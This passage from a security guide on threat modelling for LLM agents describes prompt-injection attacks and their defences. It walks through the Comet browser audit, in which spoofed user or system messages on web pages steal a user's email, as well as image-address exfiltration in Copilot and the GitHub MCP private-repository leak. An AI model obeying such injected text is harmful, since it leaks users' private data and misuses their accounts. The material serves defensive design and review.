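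Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, uses STRIDE for the system as a whole and adds a second list for the language-model parts. The name stands for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He intends the list to help reviewers think of threats, so a threat need not fit neatly under one heading. At the shop, a reviewer considering "hallucination" might realize that the assistant could invent a refund policy. Under "anthropomorphization", the reviewer might think of a developer who writes "never refund twice" in the system prompt and expects the model to follow it as an employee would.

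Shostack rates his list as easy to learn and low in detail. He left out defenses on purpose, and the list has no letter for stored memory or for messages between agents, so it would not be enough for a complicated agent.

MAESTRO, from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, is much broader. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the ecosystem in which agents meet users and other agents. The threats listed for each layer could help the shop's reviewer notice parts missing from the diagram, such as a monitoring system whose data an attacker could falsify to hide a theft.

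MAESTRO's layers sort parts by their technical role, so knowing a part's layer is little help in working out who can influence it. It can also be hard to decide which layer a threat belongs in. Huang puts tool misuse in layer 7, while *Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security firm Bishop Fox, puts it in layer 4. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) places tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another. A threat put in the wrong layer has still been found, but a company that gives each layer to a different team could end up with nobody responsible for tools. The numbering may also change, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open review in June, has ten layers.

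Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 Troopers security conference, divides an agent into five zones instead:

- Input surfaces, which get no trust at all.
- Planning and reasoning, where the agent should give no trust to instructions found in the context window.
- Tool execution, with only the trust that the current task needs.
- Memory and state, whose trustworthiness is uncertain because earlier sessions or other users may have written to it.
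- Communication between agents, where a message deserves no more trust than the worst input its sender has read.

Schneider's checklist covers each handover between zones. One item is whether unchecked tool output can enter memory. At the shop, checking this would reveal a route from a stranger's email to a saved note and then to a later conversation. A customer's message and a stranger's email both enter through the input zone with no trust, although the customer may request a refund for their own order and the stranger may not. The chat window has no zone of its own, but a checklist item on outbound paths that an attacker can reach should lead the reviewer to its images.

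A reviewer also has to think about who might gain from misleading the agent. Bishop Fox describes an agent that books the cheapest flight for an employee. A vendor could move part of the ticket price into fees, so the agent chooses a more expensive flight while appearing to do its job. This could happen without any component failing or the vendor injecting any instructions.

Nobody can yet show which of these aids finds the most flaws. Jedrzejewski and colleagues note that the field has no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Shostack rates MAESTRO as very hard to learn, but he is comparing it with his own product. The shop could sensibly use STRIDE across the whole diagram, PHANTOM-B at the model, and Schneider's checklist for the memory store. MAESTRO seems better suited to a company that runs its own models and infrastructure and has time for a longer review.

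### Whether ordinary diagrams are enough for agents

Shostack says data flow diagrams need no extension to cover language models or the servers that supply them with tools. Bishop Fox objects that an ordinary diagram gives each part one fixed role, while an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. Leath and Huang argue that an agent's trust boundaries are dynamic, because the model's behavior at runtime determines which ones the data crosses. Schneider considers a diagram that shows none of the boundaries between his zones to be just an optimistic component diagram.

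The choice of symbol affects which threats a reviewer finds. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew their model as a process because they planned to run it themselves. If they had used a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. A reviewer who followed the symbols mechanically could then overlook tampering at the model, even though injected instructions work the same way wherever the model runs. The reviewer might still find that threat on the arrows leading to the model.

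The argument about dynamic boundaries is less convincing for a system like the shop's. The model chooses during a conversation whether to call the refund tool, but the developers connected that tool in advance and chose the account it uses. A diagram that shows every possible call is complete, even if nobody can predict which call comes next. The sources of the text in the context window do change, but labels on the arrows can show the possible ones.

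Leath and Huang's argument is stronger when an agent can run any code or connect to new tools by itself, because nobody can list the arrows beforehand. The reviewer can still draw the sandbox, which limits the files, network and credentials that the code can use, and treat everything inside it as one untrusted part.

Even the critics keep much of the older method. Bishop Fox finds that STRIDE is enough when its booking agent only works with an internal database, because a conventional program in the same place would face much the same threats. Schneider presents his zones as an addition to STRIDE. The ordinary diagram symbols are adequate for most agents if the reviewer labels each arrow to show whose text it carries and draws the path by which stored notes return to the agent.

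Keeping the diagram current may be harder than drawing it. Leath and Huang describe developers who add a tool or edit the system prompt after the first assessment, until the threat model no longer matches the system. To address this, they promote TITO, a program that scans each proposed code change and reports only the threats that change introduces. On a sample agent with five tools, TITO identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds. They don't compare these findings with a human reviewer's. Few people could follow a diagram with 169 data flows, so someone has to decide which ones matter. In Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025), the client's own team chooses which parts of the threat model are worth maintaining.

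### The Comet audit

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. Comet's sidebar assistant can read web pages and operate the browser much as a person would. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* in February 2026.

The reviewers divided the product into two main trust zones. The user's machine held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two zones because they could fetch web pages, control the browser and search its history.

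This map showed how private data could leak. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, the page's text entered the assistant's context window. An attacker who wrote that text could include instructions for the assistant to open Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the user's email and send it to the attacker's server. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's pages, but the assistant could read pages from both sites and carry text between them. The attacker's page and the user's email both reach the assistant through the same browser, so the two zones alone don't show this danger, and a reviewer also has to label who wrote each page.

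Trail of Bits used four injection techniques, often in combination, to build five working exploits along this path. One technique presented the attacker's instructions as guidance for summarizing the page. Another disguised them as a security check, such as the tests websites use to tell people from programs. The other two imitated system instructions and messages from the user. In one exploit, a fake user message on one page granted a permission that the instructions on a second page relied on.

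One exploit worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. A tester who had spelled everything correctly might have concluded that the assistant resisted this attack, although the path to the user's email was still open. This is a good reason to map a system before attacking it. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the audit shows that the thefts were possible but not how often they would have worked. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the review helped close the gaps before launch.

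Trail of Bits draws five recommendations from the audit:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows from the start, with attention to threats specific to AI.
2. Separate system instructions, user input and external content, and apply different validation rules to each.
3. Test regularly with a library of injection techniques, including attacks in several steps.
4. Give the agent only the permissions its main function needs, then check what it can actually reach.
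5. Validate, sanitize and monitor the model's input, as for any other untrusted input.

The second and fifth recommendations can reduce the risk but not remove it, because models don't reliably separate instructions from data and, as Brauchler argues, natural language cannot be sanitized.

Limiting permissions would have blocked the Gmail exploits most directly, but it is awkward for a browser assistant, whose appeal is that it can work in the user's accounts. Summarizing a page doesn't require those accounts, so Perplexity could have the assistant summarize pages in a session that is not logged in anywhere, and give it access to the user's accounts only for tasks that need them.

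## Tracing untrusted data to sensitive actions

After finishing the map, the reviewer looks for people who can put text into a source and cause an effect at a sink that they have no right to cause. Brauchler's Black Hat slides list three techniques for this: following trust along each data flow, pairing sources with sinks in a matrix, and replacing the models in the diagram with attackers.

### Following trust along each flow

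The reviewer picks a source, notes the least trusted person who can write to it, and follows the text through the system. When text from two sources is combined, the result gets the lower of their two trust levels. Anything derived from it keeps that trust level until code reduces it to a number or a choice from a fixed list.

At the shop, a delivery note keeps its label from checkout through the order record to the context window. A product review travels further, from a form to a search index, then into another customer's context window and onto that customer's screen. Brauchler judges how severe such flaws are by their effect on other users, so the security reviewer marks every point where text enters another user's session.

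### The source-sink matrix

Reviewers can easily miss a pair when they follow flows one by one, so they also put every source and sink in a table. Brauchler's example has four sources and three sinks, and he marks five of the 12 cells "N/A". One of the five is for a user's profile and the replies to that user, presumably because users who mislead the model there affect no one else. But he labels the cell for the same profile and a tool that writes internal configuration "excessive agency". Reviewers therefore have to rate each pair instead of rating sources and sinks separately.

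Suppose the shop's code shows that all customers share one memory store, that refunds go back to the card that paid, and that chat and email run in separate sessions. The application fetches only the logged-in customer's orders during a chat, but in an email session it looks up any order the email mentions. The matrix then looks like this:

| Source | Chat window | Refund tool | Email tool | Memory store |
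|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer messages | Acceptable | Wrongful refund | Fraudulent mail | Planted note |
| Help articles | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Product reviews | Stolen conversation | Wrongful refund | Stolen order details | Planted note |
| Incoming email | Stolen conversation, by way of a planted note | Wrongful refund | Stolen order details | Planted note |
| Order records | Acceptable | Wrongful refund | Fraudulent mail | Planted note |

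Six cells are acceptable. Staff write the help articles, and customers who mislead the model through a message or delivery note see the result only on their own screens. The help-article cells would change if the shop let suppliers write articles. The other 14 need a closer look:

| Path | Who controls the text | What the sink can do | Who is harmed | Check in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to refund tool | The customer chatting | Refund any order | The shop | System prompt |
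| Message to email tool | The customer chatting | Write to anyone as the shop | Recipients | None |
| Message to memory | The customer chatting | Add notes to later chats | Later customers | None |
| Review to chat window | Any account holder | Show text, load images | The customer asking | Abuse filter |
| Review to refund tool | Any account holder | Refund any order | The shop | Abuse filter, system prompt |
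| Review to email tool | Any account holder | Send order details to anyone | The customer asking | Abuse filter |
| Review to memory | Any account holder | Add notes to later chats | Later customers | Abuse filter |
| Email to chat window, through a note | Anyone | Show text, load images | Later customers | Spam filter |
| Email to refund tool | Anyone | Refund any order | The shop | Spam filter, system prompt |
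| Email to email tool | Anyone | Send order details to anyone | Customers whose orders it looks up | Spam filter |
| Email to memory | Anyone | Add notes to later chats | Later customers | Spam filter |
| Delivery note to refund tool | The customer who typed it | Refund any order | The shop | System prompt |
| Delivery note to email tool | The customer who typed it | Write to anyone as the shop | Recipients | None |
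| Delivery note to memory | The customer who typed it | Add notes to later chats | Later customers | None |

The abuse filter looks for insults, the spam filter looks for advertising, and the system prompt only tells the model which orders qualify for a refund, so none of these checks is an access control. Whoever writes the delivery note can also use the chat, so the note adds no new attacker, but a filter on chat messages would miss the note.

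The table also helps with planning repairs. Four of the five sources can cause a wrongful refund, so one check at the refund tool would cover four cells. Cleaning up the sources would take separate work on each and still leave the tool exposed to any source added later.

### A flaw that no component has on its own

Suppose one team at the shop builds a search that puts strangers' reviews into answers, and another builds a chat window that loads images from any web address. The search would be tolerable if the window showed only text, because a review might mislead a reader but couldn't send the conversation elsewhere. Loading images would also be tolerable if staff wrote all the text. Neither team would discover, by examining only its own feature, that the two together let a reviewer steal a customer's conversation. A review can lead the model to add an image whose address contains part of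 the chat, and the customer's browser sends that address to the attacker's server when it fetches the image.

Schneider describes a real case of this kind, which researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A stranger's email with hidden text could sit unopened in a mailbox until the owner asked Copilot to summarize recent messages. Copilot's answer then leaked private content through an image address. Schneider says that email intake, retrieval, model access and tool connections had each passed their own checks. Microsoft has since mitigated the flaw.

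For paths through several components, Schneider recommends attack trees. The reviewer puts the attacker's goal at the top and the steps it requires below, then marks whether all the steps must succeed or any one is enough. To steal a shop customer's order details, an attacker has to plant instructions, get the application to retrieve them, get the model to follow them, and send the details out. The last step can use either an image or an email, so blocking only images doesn't prevent the theft.

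Reviewers can also estimate how often each control in a tree stops an attack. In Schneider's illustration, a classifier stops about 85% of injections and another guardrail stops about 70%. If the two miss attacks independently, about 4.5% of injections (0.15 × 0.30) get past both. Recalculating with a control removed shows how much the design depends on it. The rates are usually guesses, so the calculation is better for comparing fixes than for predicting losses.

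### Replacing the models with attackers

Brauchler calls his third technique Models As Threat Actors. The reviewer imagines a hostile person in place of every model in the diagram and lists what that person could read, change or prevent. For more precision, the reviewer can replace only the models that receive untrusted data.

At the shop, the person could refund any order, write to any address in the shop's name, plant notes, and read whatever the application puts in the context window. They could not read the payment account's password, because the application keeps it outside the context window.

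The exercise also reveals harm from inaction, which reviewers can easily miss when looking for dangerous tool calls. In Brauchler's example, a model decides when conditions in a factory are dangerous enough to stop production. A hostile model could leave the machines running while lives are at risk, or repeatedly stop them for no reason. He would keep the model but add ordinary code that halts production under conditions known to be dangerous.

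The exercise assumes that the attacker always succeeds, so it shows the worst case but not how likely it is. Test results for recent models suggest that most attempts would fail. A reviewer who reports every reachable action as an emergency will soon lose the developers' attention, so reviewers have to rate the findings in a separate step.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers who don't have time for a matrix can use one of two shortcuts. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of the following:

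- Access to private data.
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model.
- The ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

Some agents have access to private data, read untrusted content and can send data outside the system. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that get the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users who combine tools to avoid having all three of these capabilities together.

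Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

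Changing state means altering something, such as a file or an account. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with a fresh context window, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs at least a person's approval or another reliable means of validation.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
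| What needs protection | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Harm covered | Data theft | The most severe results of prompt injection |
| Remedy | Remove one condition | Keep to two per session, or supervise |

Any agent with the trifecta also has all three of Meta's properties, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose the shop adds an agent that reads emailed complaints and can delete customer accounts but can't send anything out. The trifecta doesn't cover this agent because nobody can steal data through it, yet a stranger's email could still make it delete accounts. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledged this gap and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes.

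Willison then objected that Meta's original diagram labeled every combination of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the power to change state, which he said can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without [B] may therefore write freely, but only to systems that don't matter, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

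On Ayzenberg's reading, the account-deleting agent has all three properties and needs supervision. That conclusion is right, but applying the rule this way takes more judgment than it seems to. A destructive tool satisfies both [B] and [C], and someone has to decide which systems matter. A developer who takes [B] to mean only private data would still approve the agent.

Counting by session creates other problems. Meta allows an agent to browse the web without sensitive access and then make a one-way switch to internal systems, with communication disabled. Disabling communication prevents data theft, but text from the web is still in the context window, so the agent would also have to be unable to change those systems. Notes saved in one session can also bring untrusted text into a later session that appears to have none.

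Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false statements in its answers, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. At the shop, a planted review that only discourages customers from buying a competitor's kettle would break neither rule.

### The GitHub MCP leak

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public and private repositories. Its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, lets an agent work with a user's repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a stranger could use this connection to read the user's private repositories.

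The researchers created an account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. The leak happened in four steps:

1. The attacker filed an issue, which is a public bug report, on the game. It contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent read the issue and fetched information from the private repositories.
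4. The agent put this information into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The demonstration exposed the names of private projects, the fictional owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server worked with the user's account. Invariant Labs found no bug in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

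Both shortcuts reveal the flaw in this design. The agent could read private repositories, had a stranger's issue in its context window, and could write to a public place. Willison points out that one MCP server supplied all three conditions.

Claude Desktop, however, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Meta accepts human approval as supervision, so the set-up nominally complied with the Rule of Two. But Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, and the agent then violates the rule even though its tools haven't changed. Meta also notes that a compliant design can fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. A reviewer should record how approval is set up and whether people really read the requests.

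Invariant Labs proposed a rule, enforced in code, that an agent may use only one repository per session. The rule works because it compares each call with earlier ones. On the project page *Exfil through an approved tool*, the developer akhilesharora notes that a list of permitted tool names would have let every step through, since the user had approved each tool. The one-repository rule would have stopped this leak, but an attacker could still make the agent propose unwanted changes to the public game.

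### Outward channels and recent defenses

Outward communication is usually the easiest of the three conditions to remove, according to Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. It doesn't block injections, so a planted instruction can still distort an answer.

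Reviewers can easily miss that a tool for fetching pages can also leak data, since each request sends out the page's address. Claude's page-fetching tool used to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used links on fetched pages to extract a user's name, city and employer. The attacker's site offered a choice of links, and the ones the model chose spelled out these details. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

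Some Anthropic staff think the trifecta may be solved. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent on 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could recognize a malicious package if a project's instructions presented installing it as an ordinary step in running the tests. As with the browser test, a run without failures doesn't rule out vulnerable scenarios. For an agent that holds production passwords, removing one of the trifecta's conditions is still safer.

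### Rating a finding

Reviewers rate a finding so that its owner knows what to repair first. Three things matter most:

- Impact, meaning the worst the sink can do and to whom. A wrongful refund costs the shop the price of an order, while a planted note could expose many customers.
- Attacker access. Anyone can send the shop an email, but only account holders can post a review, and a review has no effect until a customer asks about that product.
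- Reliability, meaning how often the attack works and whether the attacker can try again. A low success rate lowers the rating very little if attempts are free and nobody notices the failures.

Many companies also want a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The Copilot flaw scored 9.3, according to Schneider. CVSS fits such flaws poorly, partly because it rates attack complexity only as low or high and can't record that an attack works in 17% of attempts. ai-era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unofficial summary, criticizes CVSS for treating a vulnerability as a fixed property of code, when the danger of an AI flaw depends on the system's tools and autonomy. The criticism is fair for the basic score, though CVSS has optional adjustments for an organization's environment.

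Flaws that arise from combining products are harder still. Security teams normally attach a CVSS score to an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products. akhilesharora found no CVE entry for the GitHub leak and no response from GitHub. The Copilot flaw did get an entry, perhaps because one company owned all the parts.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for agents. The current version, v0.8, dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It starts from a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, then accounts for ten factors that amplify risk, a threat multiplier and existing mitigations, so the final score also reflects the agent's surroundings.

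The arithmetic is open to doubt, and OWASP includes a caveat about it. Low, medium and high are ranked, but the step from low to medium may not equal the step from medium to high, so a sum of these ratings can look more exact than the judgments behind it. OWASP also acknowledges that its ten risk categories overlap. The shop's refund flaw could count as tool misuse, an access control violation or manipulation of the agent's goal. A score helps sort a long list, but the owner also needs the reasons in words.

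### Confirming a flaw when the model's behavior varies

A tester who sends the shop one malicious email and gets no refund learns very little. It is better to test the surrounding code and the model separately, on a copy of the shop with invented customers.

The tester first bypasses the model and sends the application a hand-written refund call for an order that belongs to someone else. Ordinary code should behave the same way each time, so a few attempts are enough. If the refund goes through, this confirms that the check is missing, however well the model resists prompt injection.

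The tester next runs many trials to find out whether text from the source can make the model produce that call. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Thirty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of almost 10%. Brauchler suggests repeating or rewording a prompt to gain confidence in a result. If a fixed random seed makes the model's output repeatable, the tester has to reword the prompt, because repeating it would produce the same output.

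The tester also needs a control, such as the same emails without the malicious instruction. If those also lead to refunds, the assistant is making mistakes even without an attack, and the fix may be different. A useful record includes the number of attempts and successes, along with the model version, system prompt, settings and filters, since changing any part of this setup can change the success rate.

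If an attack would take too long to try and reviewers rely on the architect's answers instead, their report should say that they inferred the flaw from the design and did not demonstrate it.

### A finding for the shop assistant

A usable finding lets a developer who was not at the review understand the flaw, reproduce it and know when it is fixed. The shop and the test results below are invented.

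| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A stranger's email can cause a refund on any order |
| Path | Incoming email, context window, refund tool |
| Attacker needs | An email account and an order number. No shop account is necessary. |
| Cause | The application carries out every refund call through a payment account that can refund any order. No code checks who asked or whether the order qualifies. |
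| Evidence | The application accepted 10 of 10 handwritten calls for another test customer's order. Seven of 40 malicious emails led to a refund, which suggests a true rate between about 9% and 32%. None of 40 control emails did. |
| Harm | The shop loses money. Refunds go to the card that paid, so an attacker profits by refunding their own order and keeping the goods. Others can cause losses without profiting. |
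| Rating | High. Anyone can try as often as they like, and the shop has no limit on the total refunded. |
| Repair | Remove the refund tool from email sessions. In chats, have code check that the logged-in customer owns the order and that it qualifies. |
| Retest | Repeat the handwritten calls from an email session and from another customer's chat. The application must refuse all of them. |
| Limits | The tests used one model version with the spam filter on. Nobody has searched the logs for earlier abuse. |

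The retest uses handwritten calls because a model update could cut the email attack's success rate to zero while leaving the refund tool just as exposed. The shop might then close the finding, and the attack would work again with the next model or the next attacker who found better wording.

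## Excess permissions and misused authority

The shop's assistant can refund any order, which is far more than its job requires. Security engineers call this flaw excessive agency, meaning that a model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Reviewers often find it alongside two others. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. A standing credential is a password, key or token that still works after the task that required it is over.

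### Telling the flaws apart

| Flaw | Question for the reviewer | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Could the agent do its job with less? | A program that only summarizes mail can also send it | Remove the tool or permission |
| Confused deputy | Can someone get the agent to do what they may not do themselves? | A stranger's email makes a mail agent forward invoices | Check each action against the rights of whoever caused it |
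| Standing credential | Would a stolen copy still work next month? | A chatbot's token opens customer records long after the chat | Issue credentials that expire with the task |

An agent can be a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority, even when it has only the permissions it needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an assistant that summarizes its owner's mail through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Removing the plugin's sending function stops the theft without affecting the summaries. But an assistant that also answers mail needs to read and send messages, so a reviewer would find no excess permission to remove, and the same attack may still work.

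Excessive agency also does harm without an attacker, for example when a model misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong folder. A thief who steals a standing credential, such as a token, can use it directly without going through the model.

NCC Group uses "excessive agency" more narrowly, for a model that can call functions that exceed the rights of its user or of the people whose data it reads. If an assistant reads only its owner's notes but has a tool for deleting them that it doesn't need, OWASP would call that excessive agency and NCC Group would not. The broader meaning is more useful in a review, because the unneeded tool is a risk even if the owner is entitled to use it.

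Excessive agency is third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, after prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It was sixth in the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' judgment against thousands of real incidents this time.

### Hardy's compiler

The name "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file called STAT, so the staff let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler wrote the output over the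 billing information.

The compiler had permission to change the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission on its own directory. The compiler could not specify which of the two the operating system should apply to a particular file.

The compiler also had excess permission, since it needed access only to STAT. Limiting it to that file would have protected the billing file but left the flaw in place, because a user could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds anyone attempting a different solution that STAT needs protection too.

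Tymshare first added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize their holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Nobody can pass on a capability for the billing file unless they already have one.

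This solution only partly carries over to language models. Each write in the compiler's code is for either statistics or debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to it. A model's output doesn't reliably show whether its owner's request or a stranger's email led to a tool call. If the application gives the model a capability for the owner's task, the stranger may be able to use it too.

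### Least privilege for tools

Reviewers can still remove a good deal of risk by applying least privilege. OWASP separates three kinds of excess, which developers repair in different places:

- Excess functionality belongs to the tool. A plugin chosen for reading documents may also modify and delete them, or a plugin from an early trial may still be connected. Tools that run any command are the worst case. If an application only has to write a file, OWASP recommends a tool that does just that.
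- Excess permission belongs to the account behind the tool. An assistant that recommends products may need to read one table of a database, while its account can read every table and delete records.
- Excess autonomy means that the agent carries out high-impact actions without anyone's approval.

Both the tool and its account are worth fixing, because if developers hide the deletion function from the model but leave the account able to delete, a bug in the reading tool could still make deletion possible. A limit set in the database holds even when the tool is faulty. OWASP also recommends logging and limits on how often a tool can run, but classes these as ways to reduce the damage.

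Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody can predict what an agent will need. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test might have to read almost any file in the project. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this problem among its open questions. A sensible starting point is to let the agent read one project and change a copy of it, then grant any further access for a single task. The agent will interrupt people more often, and some owners will give it broad access to avoid that.

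### "Delete this user" under two designs

Suppose the library's assistant serves both borrowers and staff. An administrator opens a borrower's record and types "delete this user". In the first design, the application handles the request with a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person:

1. The application puts the record, including the borrower's number, into the context window.
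2. The model produces a call to the deletion tool with that number.
3. The application runs the deletion function under the service account, which may delete any borrower.
4. The function is supposed to check first that the person chatting is an administrator. Every other sensitive function needs a check of its own.

If a developer forgets the check in one function, the database still accepts the deletion because the service account is allowed to make it. Any borrower can then ask the assistant to delete someone else. Testers may not notice, since deletions requested by an administrator still work as expected. Engineers say such a design fails open, because the mistake gives people access they should not have.

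The second design follows NCC Group's advice to use the same authorization as the rest of the website:

1. The model produces a call to the deletion tool, with no borrower's number and no proof of identity.
2. The back end, which is the server code behind the website, looks up which record the administrator has open and fills in the number.
3. The back end attaches the administrator's session token, a code by which the website recognizes someone who has logged in.
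4. It sends the request to the interface that the website's ordinary delete button uses. That interface checks whether the session belongs to an administrator.

If the developer forgets to attach the token, the design fails closed. The interface refuses a request that doesn't identify a user, so deletion fails even for administrators and the developer finds the mistake in the first test. The model never sees the token, so no visitor can get it to reveal one. If the administrator names a borrower without opening a record, the website can show the matching records and let the administrator pick one.

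| What happens | Service account with full rights | User's own session |
|---|---|---|
| A developer forgets the authorization step | Anyone can delete borrowers | Nobody can delete borrowers |
| A borrower asks to delete someone else | The outcome depends on that function's check | The interface refuses |
| Injected text gives another borrower's number | The wrong borrower may lose their account | The back end ignores the number |
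| Injected text asks to delete the open record | The borrower may lose their account | The borrower may lose their account |

The second design works only if the ordinary interface checks permissions properly. At McHire, the interface returned any applicant's record to any account, so attaching the user's session would not have helped.

### How injected text misuses the user's own rights

A session shows who is logged in, not whose words led to a tool call. If the administrator asks the assistant to summarize readers' comments while a record is open, an instruction in a comment could make the assistant delete a borrower. The interface would accept the deletion because administrators are allowed to delete borrowers. Keeping the borrower's number out of the model's control limits the loss to the open record, but some arguments have to be left to the model. For example, a mail assistant often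 has to choose a recipient from what it reads.

The GitHub leak happened even though the agent used its owner's account and read only repositories that the owner could read. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions stops people from exceeding their own permissions through it, but a stranger can still exploit the user's permissions through the agent.

The application should therefore check whether the user may take an action, whether the current task needs it, and whether the least trusted author in the context window should be able to cause it. Narrow access can limit the application to actions the task needs. OWASP suggests connecting the mail summarizer through OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it a password. With read-only access, the summarizer can't send mail, whatever it reads. An assistant that has to answer mail does need to send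 it, so designers still have to keep untrusted authors from misusing that ability, either by separating untrusted text from the power to act or by asking a person to approve.

### The procurement agent in the joint guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance by six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The New Zealand agency's page, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), dates it to 1 May 2026. Its section on privilege describes an invented organization that lets an agent approve purchases and deal with vendors:

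1. To avoid delays, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges.
4. With carefully written requests, the attacker has the agent change contracts and approve payments.
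5. The logs record these actions under the agent's trusted identity, so they look legitimate and the organization is slow to notice.

The agencies call this a confused deputy. That term fits the written requests, but an attacker who takes over a tool and inherits the agent's access doesn't need to trick the agent. Giving the tool its own narrow credentials would address the takeover, and checking who asked for each payment would address the requests. The broad access is excessive agency, and it also became standing authority because nobody reviewed it after deployment.

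The agencies also give simpler examples of excess permissions, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. In another example, an agent that installs software updates can write almost anywhere on company devices. When an employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent deletes the logs. Checking the employee's rights would have prevented this, because the employee had no authority over the logs.

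Permissions can also be out of date when the agent uses them. According to the guidance, an application that checks permissions only at startup may act on a stale "allow" decision. The guidance recommends checking every request against policy at a central decision point, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. It also advises replacing ordinary long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends.

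Code can enforce these measures. The same list includes reputation scores that lower an agent's trust level after unusual behavior, which work more like a guardrail. The agencies don't rank their recommendations, so a team with little time might start with the wrong ones. They also tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that approves payments on its own, even if its credentials were perfect.

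### Agents with several users or none

Binding an agent to a user's session is simple when one person is logged in. A shared agent in a company chat channel may receive requests from both an intern and the finance director. If it has a single account with access to everything either of them may see, the intern can use it to look up salaries. The application can instead use the permissions of whoever asks, but then an answer to the director may reveal salaries to the whole channel. When everyone in the channel will see an answer, the application should fetch only what every member may read.

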